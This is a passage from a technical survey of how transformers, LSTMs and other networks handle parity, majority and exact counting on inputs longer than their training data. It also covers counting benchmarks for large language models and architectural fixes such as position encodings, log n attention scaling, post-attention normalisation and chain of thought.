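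Low sensitivity does not guarantee that a task extends to longer inputs either. In a random string of 0s, 1s and 2s, the label "the last symbol other than a 2 is a 0" depends on about 1.5 symbols on average at any length, namely the last 0 or 1 and any 2s after it. By Hahn and Rofin's measure this is almost as easy as the first symbol and far easier than majority, but Huang and colleagues' transformers failed to extend it to longer strings. Sensitivity explains why parity is hard but does not identify every hard task.

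Results also differ on whether networks can learn parity even at the training lengths. Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers could not fit strings of 8 to 32 symbols, and Kövér and colleagues' networks failed at length 100, while Huang and colleagues fitted lengths up to 50 perfectly. The choice of training strings may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues drew the number of ones uniformly, so many of their strings contained only a few ones or a few zeros, and a network can learn small counts before large counts. With fair random bits at length 50, fewer than one string in a hundred million has three ones or fewer. None of these differences in training made parity extend to longer inputs when the network had to answer in a single step.

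## Exact counting in recurrent networks, transformers and large language models

A network that can count the ones in a string exactly can also solve majority and parity. Exact counting is harder for a transformer than majority vote because attention computes an average, which does not determine the count.

### Recovering a count from an average

Uniform attention over a string of length n returns p = k/n, where k is the number of ones. A string of 3 ones and a string of 500 ones both give p = 1. A network can find the majority in both from p alone, but to count the ones it must also have n and multiply p by n.

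A start symbol in front of every input can supply the input length n. If attention is uniform over the n + 1 positions, the start symbol gets a weight of 1/(n + 1) and the k ones together get k/(n + 1). Dividing the ones' share by the start symbol's share gives k. For 1 0 1 1 0, the shares are 3/6 and 1/6, so the count is 3. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2025) describes a solution of this kind, in which layer normalisation and the feed-forward network recover k from the two shares.

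With exact arithmetic this works at every length, but the precision it needs grows with n. The table compares two lengths, with half the symbols being ones:

| | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible votes | 2 | 2 |
| Possible counts | 11 | 1,001 |
| Gap between neighbouring values of p | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Error in p that a correct count tolerates | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Error in n that a correct count tolerates | 10% | 0.1% |
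| Weight on the start symbol | 0.091 | 0.001 |

As with parity, a small error in p therefore gives a wrong count before it gives a wrong majority vote. If a network's estimate of p is always 0.01 too low, rounding still gives the right count at n = 10, but at n = 1,000 every count is off by 10. The vote at that length is wrong only for strings with 501 to 510 ones, about 23 per cent of random strings.

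Majority vote has one decision boundary, at p = 1/2 for every length, whereas exact counting has n boundaries that all move when n changes. A network that learned the counting boundaries as fixed values of p at one length would therefore have them in the wrong places at another.

Short training strings also leave the scale of the count uncertain. Suppose a network given a string with k ones outputs s times k, rounded to the nearest whole number, where s should be 1. To fit every count up to N, s only has to be within 1/(2N) of 1, the same tolerance that training leaves for the cut in a majority vote. If s is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the network has a one in ten chance of being right on a string with 10N ones, whereas a vote with an equally uncertain cut is right on about 91 per cent of random strings at ten times the training length.

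Longer inputs can also require answers that a network never gave in training. A majority network reuses the same two answers at every length, but a network trained on counts up to 50 has no practice in answering 51. Unless experimenters teach the larger numbers some other way, the network will fail the test simply because it never learned to output them.

### Running counters

A recurrent network can add one to a number in its state whenever it reads a one, so it does not have to recover the count from an average. How far it can count depends on the formula that updates the state.

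A simple recurrent network usually passes each new state through tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. If a state h starts at 0 and becomes tanh(h + 0.01) each time the network reads a 1, the first few 1s each add about 0.01. But h levels off near 0.305, so each new 1 adds only about 0.001 after 50 of them and less than 0.00001 after 100. Reducing the 0.01 step extends the range, but counting ten times as far requires a step about 30 times smaller, which makes neighbouring counts harder to tell apart.

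The long short-term memory network (LSTM) avoids this with its memory cell c, which it updates by the formula

new c = f · c + i · g.

The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change g lies between −1 and 1. With f = i = 1, the cell keeps its old value and adds g. If g is +1 for each 1 in the input and −1 for each 0, the cell holds the running tally needed for majority vote. No function squashes the cell value c, so it can keep growing.

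Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that this makes the LSTM strictly more powerful than both the simple recurrent network with tanh and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a popular simplification of the LSTM, when numbers have limited precision. The GRU sets its new state to a weighted average of the old state and a value between −1 and 1, so the state can never leave that range. Weiss and colleagues add that training can easily reach and maintain counting in an LSTM, because each gate only has to be at one end of its range, whereas counting in a GRU needs exact values in between.

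They tested this on strings of m a's followed by m b's. A counter can recognise them by adding one for each a, subtracting one for each b and checking that it ends at zero. Each network had one layer and a state of ten numbers, and was trained on strings up to m = 100. The LSTM was right up to m = 256, beyond which it began to reject correct strings and accept strings with one b too many. The GRU was already accepting strings with an extra b at m = 39, within its training range. On 1,000 test strings with m up to about 200, the LSTM scored 100 per cent and the GRU 87 per cent.

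### Where learned counters drift

The LSTM's cell value clearly rises and then falls on a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, but the network misclassifies the string. Weiss and colleagues attribute this error to the gates never quite reaching the ends of their ranges. The cell might go up by 0.99 on each a but down by only 0.98 on each b, and the difference accumulates. If the network accepts whenever the cell is within half a unit of zero, a first failure just after m = 256 implies a mismatch of about 0.002 per pair of a and b.

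The forget gate can cause drift too. With f = 0.999, a cell that adds 1 at every step holds about 95 after 100 steps and 632 after 1,000, and its value can never exceed 1,000.

Drift causes errors in counting at shorter lengths than in majority voting. A cell that adds 0.99 for each one and ignores zeros rounds to the wrong count from 51 ones onwards. For majority, a cell that adds 0.99 for each one and subtracts 0.98 for each zero is positive when the fraction of ones, p, exceeds 0.98/1.97, or about 0.4975. Transformers learn misplaced thresholds of this kind. The cell classifies every string of odd length up to 197 correctly, and about 92 per cent of random strings of length 1,001. The LSTM's strong majority results in the experiments of Butoi and colleagues therefore do not imply that it could have returned the counts.

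LSTMs seem biased towards counting. In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained sequence models on data that fitted several rules equally well and tested which rule each model learned. LSTM-based models could learn to count from a single training example. Many other rules also fit that example, so the preference must come from the architecture and the training method.

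### Counting beyond the training range

Chang and Bisk ran the broadest comparison of architectures on counting. They had each model output a count at every position because they wanted tasks that require linking numbers to quantities. The count-from-a-to-b task of Zhou and colleagues does not require this.

In the shifted-start task, the string begins with a number, such as 37, followed by identical symbols, and the correct outputs are 38, 39, 40 and so on. Every number appears in training, but training strings have at most 50 symbols, while test strings have 100. In the helper-token task, training includes long strings of one symbol but only short strings of another, and the test uses long strings of the second symbol. In the modular task, the model outputs the count modulo 10. In selective counting, the string mixes ten symbols, and at each position the model outputs how often that position's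 symbol has occurred so far. These counts never exceed ten, even in the longer test strings. Two further tasks combine these.

Simply adding the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on to the training data did not help. Every transformer scored 0 per cent on counts beyond the training range.

The table gives accuracy at positions beyond the training length for networks with four layers:

| Network | Helper token | Shifted start | Modular | Selective | Selective modular |
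|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position encoding | 100% | 46% | 12% | 100% | 92% |
| Transformer, sinusoidal | 72% | 49% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Transformer, learned table | 69% | 52% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Transformer, rotary | 100% | 99% | 12% | 53% | 40% |
| Simple recurrent network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| S4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 38% |
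| Mamba | 77% | 98% | 17% | 97% | 60% |
| RWKV-v6 | 100% | 94% | 13% | 100% | 57% |

Rotary encoding, which most current language models use in some form, rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. It was the only encoding that nearly solved shifted start, but it was the worst on selective counting. Chang and Bisk suggest that it did badly there because its attention scores favour nearby positions, whereas selective counting needs scores that depend only on the symbols. It fails on modular counting because all the symbols in that task are identical, and rotary encoding changes the attention weights but not the vectors that attention averages, so the average is the same at every position. Adding a start symbol let it fit the training lengths perfectly, but its accuracy beyond them was only about 42 per cent.

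The LSTM got a perfect score on all six tasks with only one layer. S4, Mamba and RWKV are newer recurrent networks that can process the positions of a training string in parallel, and none of them generalised to longer strings on all six tasks. Chang and Bisk suspect that allowing parallel training makes the update less flexible, since these networks do not apply a nonlinear function when they pass the state from one step to the next. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding one to a running total is a linear update. S4 has the simplest linear update of the three and did best on shifted start and modular counting.

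These scores are upper limits, because Chang and Bisk report the best of five runs, each at the point in training when it scored highest on the test. Some networks had much lower medians. On shifted start, the two-layer transformer with sinusoidal encoding scored 79 per cent in its best run, but its median was 2. The four-layer Mamba had a best score of 98 and a median of 52. The LSTM's median was still 100 per cent on every task.

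The test range is also short. A counter with a random scale error that fits every count up to 50 has a 50 per cent chance of being right on every count up to 100, so the best of five such counters would make no errors 97 per cent of the time. Chang and Bisk found that the four-layer rotary transformer failed on strings four times as long as those it was trained on. The short range may explain why the simple recurrent network did so well. A squashed state can cover twice the training range if its steps are small enough, but the argument of Weiss and colleagues implies that it would eventually fail.

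### How much data counting takes

Recurrent networks also learn from fewer examples. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest training set from which a network could learn to add numbers modulo m. With m = 2 this task is parity, which keeps only the last binary digit of a count. They tested a six-layer transformer, a one-layer LSTM and a dense state-space model. The state-space model is a recurrent network in which each input symbol selects a matrix that multiplies the state. They considered a training set large enough if at least one of 15 runs learned the task on new strings of the same lengths.

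For parity, with string lengths drawn uniformly from 2 up to a maximum, they needed this many training strings:

| Network and training signal | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final answer only | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| Transformer, running answer at each symbol | 27 | 313 | about 2,000 | about 11,700 |
| LSTM, final answer only | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
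| LSTM, running answer at each symbol | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Dense state-space model, final answer only | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |

To learn the rule, the transformer needed more than a quarter of the 2,044 binary strings with 2 to 10 symbols, while the LSTM needed about 1 per cent.

Transformers did better when they wrote out all the partial sums after reading the string, a format known as chain of thought. This reduced the number of strings they needed to 198 for lengths up to 10 and 744 for lengths up to 20. Each new partial sum depends only on the previous one and the next input symbol, and the transformer can attend to both. Recurrent networks did worse in this format because they have to remember the whole input before they start writing.

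Ebrahimi and colleagues then tested whether data from one length helps at another. They trained a separate network for each length, added up the training strings these networks needed, and divided the total by the number one network needed to learn all the lengths together. A ratio well above 1 means that the network uses a shared solution across lengths. The ratio was far above 1 for the LSTM and the dense state-space model, except when they had to write out the partial sums at the end. For the transformer it was about 1 or lower in every format. With chain of thought it was 0.28, so the separate transformers together needed about a quarter as much data as the single one. The networks with high ratios were also the ones that generalised to longer strings.

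This finding may explain why transformers fail beyond their training lengths on such tasks. If the network learns a separate solution for each length, it has no solution for lengths it wasn't trained on. The evidence covers modular sums and a related task, composing permutations, both of which need only a fixed number of states. It does not cover majority, where transformers generalise fairly well to longer inputs, or unbounded counting, where a recurrent network must also avoid drift.

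### Language models on questions about a whole input

Large language models face a harder version of the same problem, because they have to recognise each item before they can count it. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from ten text-classification datasets, such as spam messages and app reviews. Each input joins many short texts, and the model answers questions such as which label is most common or how many texts have a given label. Some questions also involve dates or users. The labels do not appear in the input, so the model has to classify the texts itself.

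The prompt gives the number of texts, n, so a model doesn't need to count them. At about 49 tokens per app review, an 8,000-token input holds about 160 reviews and a 128,000-token input about 2,500. A model gets full credit for an exact answer, 0.75 for an answer that is off by one, and about 0.06 for an answer that is off by ten. An estimate that is off by 1 per cent on a count of 1,000 therefore gets almost no credit, although it would be accurate enough to decide nearly any majority vote.

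Models received the whole input in the prompt, without tools, and reasoning models could write out their reasoning first. The scores are averages over all the question types:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |

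When Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct labels, scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and longer inputs did not consistently gain more. The decline in scores with length therefore comes mostly from errors in finding and combining the items rather than from misclassifying them.

Some of the decline comes from unanswered questions rather than miscounting. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its reasoning allowance and returned no answer to 45 per cent of the questions. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32 per cent at that length, compared with 83 per cent for GPT-5, because it often described the task as impossible. GPT-5.2 was more accurate on the questions it attempted. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, helped on short inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

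A later model shows the same decline. In October 2026, Sandlund (2026, *Trained Agentic Context Management*) tested GPT-5.4 on the same kind of questions, with medium reasoning and the full document in one call. Its score fell from 0.72 at 10,000 tokens to 0.60 at 40,000 and 0.48 at 320,000, where random guessing would have scored 0.16. Each score comes from 30 questions, so differences under about 0.1 between neighbouring lengths mean little. Sandlund chose GPT-5.4 to match the release date of a smaller model in the study, so newer models may score higher.

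### Dividing the input and using tools

A model that can write and run code can use a program to keep an exact tally of any length. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists earlier results for GPT-5 on 199 of *Oolong*'s synthetic questions, with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. GPT-5 scored 59.2 per cent when it read the full document, 64.4 per cent as a recursive language model, which calls itself on pieces of the input, and 71.8 per cent as a coding agent. However, on a part of *Oolong* that uses transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, a GPT-5 agent that could search the text and run code for up to five steps scored 16 to 18 points below GPT-5 reading the transcripts directly.

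Sandlund trained a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to divide the work without code. The model has one tool that reads a slice of the document and another that starts a fresh copy of itself with a smaller task. To count, it passes each half of the document to a copy, and the copies keep halving until the pieces are short enough to read. The copies at the lowest level each count their own piece, and the copies above them add up the results. No copy handles more than 8,000 tokens.

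The training documents had at most 14,000 tokens, so the longest test documents, at 320,000, were more than 20 times as long. The score fell from 0.61 at 10,000 tokens to 0.47 at 320,000, about the same as GPT-5.4's at the longer lengths. On the counting questions alone, it fell only from 0.45 to 0.40. This method turns one long count into many short ones and some addition, but the short counts still have to be right. If each of 40 pieces has a 98 per cent chance of being counted correctly, the chance that all of them are correct is about 45 per cent.

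### Identical items and scattered records

*Oolong* mixes counting with classification, dates and users. Dai and Fan (2026) tested counting alone in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They gave 205 language models strings of identical items, such as repeated letter a's separated by commas, and asked how many there were, without letting the models use tools. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact answer more often than not.

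The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Accuracy typically fell from above 80 per cent to below 20 per cent as the number of items increased by about a tenth of the capacity. The median capacity rose 1.6-fold between the earliest and latest release years in the study, while the median context window (the longest input a model accepts) grew about 80-fold.

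How far a model can count depends on the input format. One model counted up to 89 items when commas separated them, but only up to 19 with section signs (§) as separators. Wrong answers were often round numbers or off by exactly 100, which would not happen if the running total drifted smoothly.

Shorter lists are much easier. In *The Position Curse* (2026), which used lists of up to 20 items, Qwen3.5 models counted correctly 78 per cent of the time with 2 billion weights, 96 per cent with 4 billion and 100 per cent with 9 billion. Testing only lists this short could lead readers to conclude that language models have solved counting.

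Dai and Fan compared 77 models with written reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. They explain that a note such as "37 so far" cannot be matched to a position in a string of identical items, so the model cannot find where it stopped.

Reasoning makes counting much more accurate when the items differ. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered up to 20 distinct records through long passages of unrelated text and asked 12 groups of open models how many there were. In passages of 1,000 tokens, models that answered immediately had a median accuracy of 100 per cent with 3 records, 30 per cent with 10 and 0 per cent with 20. Averaged over all record counts and passages of up to 20,000 tokens, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points,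 depending on the model group.

A reasoning model can count records by listing them one by one, searching for each in turn. Shan and colleagues roughly estimate its accuracy as (1 − γ)^N, the probability of finding all N records if each search fails independently with probability γ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, accuracy is 82 per cent for 20 records and 13 per cent for 200. Longer passages raise the failure rate of each search, and the effect compounds over the list, which is consistent with the lower accuracy they found when large counts and long passages were combined.

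### How a language model represents a count

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to add up token lengths to track how full the line is. Gurnee and colleagues found that its internal activations represent the running character count as a position on a curve in a few dimensions. Individual features respond to particular stretches of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations.

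Representing counts along a curve can leave more room between neighbouring counts than representing them as a single number. Activations have a limited size, so fitting more counts on a straight line makes the gaps between them smaller, but a path that bends through several dimensions can be longer within the same limits. The range is still finite, and a line of text has a maximum width, so this mechanism does not show that a model can count without limit. Models also do not all learn it equally well. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, found that size alone does not determine how well a model breaks lines.

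Several 2026 studies suggest that models' internal activations often contain better information about a count than their answers do. Dai and Fan fitted a linear formula to the activations of six open models and recovered the count at every depth they examined. When the string exceeded the model's capacity, the early layers' estimate still rose with the true count, but the last layer's fell. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) attributes counting failures to a mismatch between the direction that represents the count and the output head, the table that converts the final vector into a score for each token. Changing only nine rows of that table addresses the mismatch. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also distinguishes what the network represents from what it outputs.

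Being able to read a count from the activations does not prove that the model uses it there. When Dai and Fan changed the readable count at the final token, the answer almost never changed. Shifting it at every item position in the middle layers did change the answer, but only in three of the six models. Shan and colleagues also failed to steer the answer by changing the representation of the last record. The total therefore seems to be spread over the items until the model reads it out, rather than stored in one place as in an LSTM cell.

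The representation can also be too imprecise to support an exact answer. Shan and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning on the same 30 passages, each with ten records. Without reasoning, a simple classifier correctly identified a record's position in the sequence from the activations there only 46 per cent of the time. With reasoning, the classifier identified the position of items in the model's own list 98 per cent of the time. Part of that gain may come from the numbers the model wrote, because the comparison used only consecutively numbered lists. Shan and colleagues found a similar pathway when they told models to list the records without numbers, which suggests that the model also tracked the count internally.

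## Changes to the model that extend the working length

Researchers have tried four kinds of change to make transformers work on inputs longer than their training strings: new position encodings, attention scores that grow with input length, extra normalisation, and written-out intermediate steps. Each fixes a particular fault, so a change that helps a network find the first symbol of a long string may not improve its accuracy on majority vote, and may even reduce it.

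### Position encodings

Order does not matter in a majority vote, so a position encoding can only add error. Many transformers add a position vector to each symbol's vector, and the attention head averages the two together. Suppose each 1 contributes +1 and each 0 contributes −1, so that the vote is d = 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of 1s. Let c be the average contribution of the position vectors in the same direction. The network answers 1 when d + c exceeds a threshold, and training can set that threshold to cancel c at the training lengths. If c is 0.02 higher at some longer length, the cut in p moves from 0.50 to 0.49, and accuracy falls as it would for any other cut misplaced by that amount.

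Such a shift is likely with a learned position table, because its rows beyond position N are untrained. It can also happen with the sinusoidal encoding, which generalised worst to longer inputs in the majority test of Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith.

Other encodings change the attention scores. ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, so each position attends more to recent symbols. If one head at the last position scores all symbols equally except for a penalty of 0.01 per step of distance, its weighted vote matches the true majority on about 91 per cent of random strings of length 100. At length 1,000 it matches on only about 65 per cent, because the early symbols get very little weight.

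Comparisons of position encodings disagree because the tasks differ. According to *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026), earlier work found that rotary encoding extends poorly to longer sequences, ALiBi does better, and using no position encoding can be best. In *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026), ALiBi had the highest accuracy in most settings on a set of algorithmic tasks, while rotary encoding did little better than the worst possible score. Networks without a position encoding were competitive on one task but trailed overall.

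Rotary encoding did much better in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), where a two-layer transformer had to output the symbol a fixed number of places back. After training on lengths up to 16, the rotary network was perfect at length 48, while the network with a learned position table scored 0.37. Positions 1 to 16 are a third of the longer string, so the second network was probably right at the positions it had trained on and close to guessing elsewhere. The rotary head gave each distance the same share of its attention at both lengths.

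Copying from a fixed distance needs attention scores that depend on distance, while counting matching symbols needs scores that ignore it. Rotary encoding also gave mixed results in Chang and Bisk's counting experiments. The broadest recent test, by Altabaa and colleagues in October 2026, compared nine position schemes and also found that different tasks need different encodings. None of the seven theories they examined explains this, so designers still have to find a suitable encoding by experiment.

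### Keeping position numbers inside the trained range

In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) avoid unfamiliar positions. For each training sequence, they draw one random number between 0 and 1 per symbol, sort the numbers, and use them as the positions. At test time, they space the positions evenly over the same range. A model trained on 5 symbols and tested on 10 would get the test positions 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The researchers multiply both training and test positions by 1,000 and pass them to an ordinary encoding such as the sinusoidal or rotary one.

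On a copying task, a sinusoidal network with this method kept about 80 per cent accuracy at twice the training length, while a network without position encoding fell to about 20 per cent at one and a half times the training length. The test positions have to follow the same distribution as the training positions. With rotary encoding, accuracy beyond the training lengths averaged 83.7 per cent. It fell to 0 when the training positions followed a bell-shaped distribution and the test positions were evenly spaced, and recovered to 81.9 per cent when the test positions followed the bell-shaped distribution too.

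Two older methods also reuse the trained range of positions. Position interpolation squeezes the positions of a long input into that range. It did worse in these tests, but Shimizu and colleagues omitted the extra training that normally goes with it. Random integer positions require the designer to choose a maximum length in advance, and the networks took longer to learn from them.

The method should also suit majority vote. A longer string samples the same range of positions more finely, so the average position vector, and therefore c, would barely change. But Shimizu and colleagues did not test majority, and their gains on ordinary language were small. On questions longer than its context window, a language model with about 100 million weights averaged 35.8 per cent across seven commonsense benchmarks with this method and 34.5 per cent with ordinary positions. Accuracy on the synthetic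 tasks still declined as inputs got longer.

### Multiplying attention scores by log n

Attention still spreads out in longer strings when the position encoding is familiar. If a head gives the first symbol a score of 4 and every other symbol a score of 0, the softmax gives the first symbol e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of each other symbol. The other symbols together can't outweigh it in strings of up to 55 symbols, but they sometimes do in longer ones. The head's answer matches the first symbol in about 96 per cent of random strings at length 1,000 and 71 per cent at length 10,000.

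Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, used a network of this kind to explain a failure they had seen in training. They trained transformers to return the first symbol of strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols and tested them at length 1,000. None of the four groups was perfect, and those trained at length 10 did hardly better than guessing. The shorter the training strings, the less attention the first position received in the long ones.

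One remedy multiplies every attention score by log n before the softmax. A score of c then gives a symbol an unnormalised weight of n^c instead of e^c. With c = 1, the first symbol has a weight of n against a total of n − 1 for all the others, so it outweighs them at every length. With this change, the networks trained at each of the four lengths reached perfect accuracy at length 1,000.

The scaling also helped in English-to-Vietnamese translation. When Chiang and Cholak trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, the scaling raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths.

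Training still failed to solve parity in every set-up Chiang and Cholak tried, although they had set weights by hand that solve it at every length. When they varied just one of these weights, the loss oscillated so quickly that gradient descent would have had little chance of finding the right value.

### How strong the scaling should be

Several large language models already multiply their attention scores by a factor that grows with the input length n. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, list Qwen, whose factor grows as log n, and YaRN, a method for lengthening a model's context, whose factor grows as (log n)². To find the right rate, they analyse a simplified attention layer in which each position has a score of 1 with itself and a lower score ρ with every other position. They multiply these scores by γ log n, where γ is a constant.

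A position then gives itself a weight proportional to n^γ, and the other n − 1 positions together get about n^(1 + γρ). The two are equal when γ = 1/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.5 the threshold is γ = 2, and the share of attention that a position keeps for itself is:

| γ | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 97% | 99.9% |

Below the threshold, attention approaches a plain average as n grows. Without residual connections, all positions end up with the same vector and the gradients through the layer vanish, which makes training difficult. Above the threshold, each position attends only to itself, and the layer passes its input on unchanged. If the similarities between positions vary, there can also be a range of γ in which each position attends to a few relevant others. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) summarises earlier analyses of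 this kind as showing that with a factor of about log n, attention concentrates on a fixed number of tokens regardless of input length.

The log n rate depends on how the scores are distributed. In the simplified layer, all the other scores are the same distance below the top score, so the factor must grow like log n to stop their combined weight from growing in proportion to n. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the gap between the top score and most of the others widens as n grows, and a factor proportional to √(log n) is enough. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) reconciles these rates by counting how many positions have scores within each distance of the highest. This count determines the critical factor, so the required rate can differ between attention heads.

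### What the scaling does to a vote

The hand-built majority network uses the near-uniform attention that this research treats as a defect. If ones and zeros have equal attention scores, multiplying the scores by log n changes nothing. If their scores differ slightly, the scaling magnifies the difference as the string grows and the decision threshold drifts, as it can in the majority network of Zhu and Chiang.

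The harm from scaling depends on which positions collect the vote. Scaling would leave the decision threshold of Elimadi's network at 1/2, because the preferences of the ones and the zeros cancel at a tie. A transformer that answers at a single position lacks this cancellation, so scaling could shift its threshold.

### Normalising after attention

Even when the weights are right, averaging causes a second problem because each symbol's contribution shrinks as 1/n, which weakens the signal in the output. Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, study this in a task where the model reads a list of distinct tokens and must give equal probability to every token not on the list.

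In their one-layer model with uniform attention, each listed token lowers its own score by an amount proportional to 1/s, where s is the length of the list. They prove that if the model separates listed from unlisted tokens by a margin C at lengths 1 and 2, and meets a condition on the balance between tokens, it is right at every longer length. The margin at those lengths is 2C/s, so at length 8 it is a quarter of its value at length 2.

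Normalising the output of the attention step undoes some of the shrinkage, because it divides the vector by its typical size. As a rough estimate, suppose that each token in a list of length s lowers its own score by 1/s and leaves the other scores at 0. The typical size of the vector then shrinks only as 1/√s, so between lengths 1 and 8 the margin falls about 2.8-fold with normalisation, compared with 8-fold without it.

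Most current transformers normalise the input of each attention and feed-forward step, since normalising afterwards can make early training unstable. Zsámboki and colleagues compared this design with others that also normalise after the attention step. With a vocabulary of nine tokens, the networks that also normalised after attention generalised to longer lists when trained on lists of three or more tokens. Those that normalised both before and after each step needed lists of only two tokens, and generalised to some degree even from lists of one token.

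When 100 networks of each kind were trained to find the highest-priority item in lists of 5 to 16 items, those that normalised after attention were more accurate on longer lists, and their advantage grew with length. Networks with later normalisation also generalised better to longer strings of nested brackets. On two small formal languages, with training strings of up to 100 symbols, networks that normalised before and after each step did better on one language at lengths up to 460, while all the arrangements performed about equally on the other.

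For a vote, normalisation makes the output more decisive but leaves a misplaced cut where it is.

Zsámboki and colleagues also averaged the weights over the course of training. In their main task, a short list leaves many correct next tokens (13 if 3 of 16 tokens are listed), and each training example shows only one of them at random, so successive examples pull the weights in different directions. To reduce this noise, they kept a running average of the weights, corrected it for lagging behind the latest values, and used the result at test time. This improved the best networks a little in most cases. A majority vote has only one correct label, so it lacks this source of noise. Averaging might still steady the cut between the two labels, which shifts slightly with every batch of strings, but the experiments did not include a majority vote.

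### Writing out intermediate steps

None of these changes makes parity learnable at long lengths in a single step. A chain of thought changes the task instead. The model writes the running parities one by one, and each step depends on at most two symbols. This reduced the data that Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers needed for parity. Counting works the same way, with a running total in place of a parity, but the model may then have to write numbers that never occurred in training.

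*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with hard attention needs a number of written steps proportional to n to compute parity. Finding the median of a list and multiplying long numbers also take at least a linear number of steps.

The proof fixes a small, well-chosen share of the input symbols to draw the attention heads away from the rest. Every value inside the network then depends on only a few of the remaining symbols. Fixing a few more symbols for each step the model writes determines its whole output, including the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, most symbols are still free, yet the answer can no longer change. The model therefore cannot be computing parity, because changing any free symbol would reverse the correct answer.

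The same argument applies to majority, because fixing a tenth of the symbols never determines the result. A hard-attention transformer therefore also needs a chain of thought of linear length for majority, while a single softmax head needs none. The bounds can greatly overestimate the chain length that practical transformers need. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some other model of attention permits much shorter chains that training can find.

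For parity, their experiments agree with the theory. They trained softmax transformers on strings of 1 to 500 symbols. The models that wrote out every running parity succeeded throughout. Writing only every second or third one still worked, but larger gaps did not. Writing meaningless dots instead of the running parities helped much less, even when the dots outnumbered the input symbols.

### When the chain itself extends

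Amiri and colleagues trained on the whole range of lengths, so their results do not show that a chain works on strings longer than those in training. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 25 million weights on sequences of up to 30 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 60. The usual chain of running parities failed at the longer lengths. To write the next parity, the model has to find the next unread symbol, and a rule for finding it learned on short strings may not work on long ones.

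In their alternative, the model writes "even" and "odd" in turn, starting with "even", and stops when it has written one more word than there are ones in the input. For 1 0 1 1 0, which has three ones, it writes even, odd, even, odd, and the last word is the answer. At each step it only compares the number of ones in the input with the number of words written so far, without looking up a position, and a C-RASP program can do this. With this format, the networks generalised to twice the training length. Kraus and colleagues report the three best runs for each format, chosen using validation strings that were also up to twice the training length, so a typical run may do worse.

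They also prove a limit on the guarantee that Huang and colleagues established for an idealised learner. With a fixed set of symbols and standard position encodings, this guarantee covers a task with a chain of thought only if the task is in TC0, the class of problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve. In principle, chains of thought can express far more than TC0.

An unlimited supply of labels removes the limit. Kraus and colleagues place a unique label, which they call a signpost, beside each input symbol, so the chain of thought can refer to a symbol by its label. They also record changes of value instead of values. If a memory cell's log is 0 to 1, 1 to 0, 0 to 1, it has two changes to 1 and one change to 0, so the cell now holds 1. The model can work this out by counting, without finding the latest entry. With both techniques, a chain of thought can follow any computer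 program, and its length is proportional to the program's running time plus the length of the input.

When networks had to track the order of five objects through swaps, signposts alone extended their working length to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the log of changes improved the networks further. Signposts in the prompt also helped three openly available language models on similar tasks with 10 to 30 items, mostly at the longer lengths.

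### When one pass is enough

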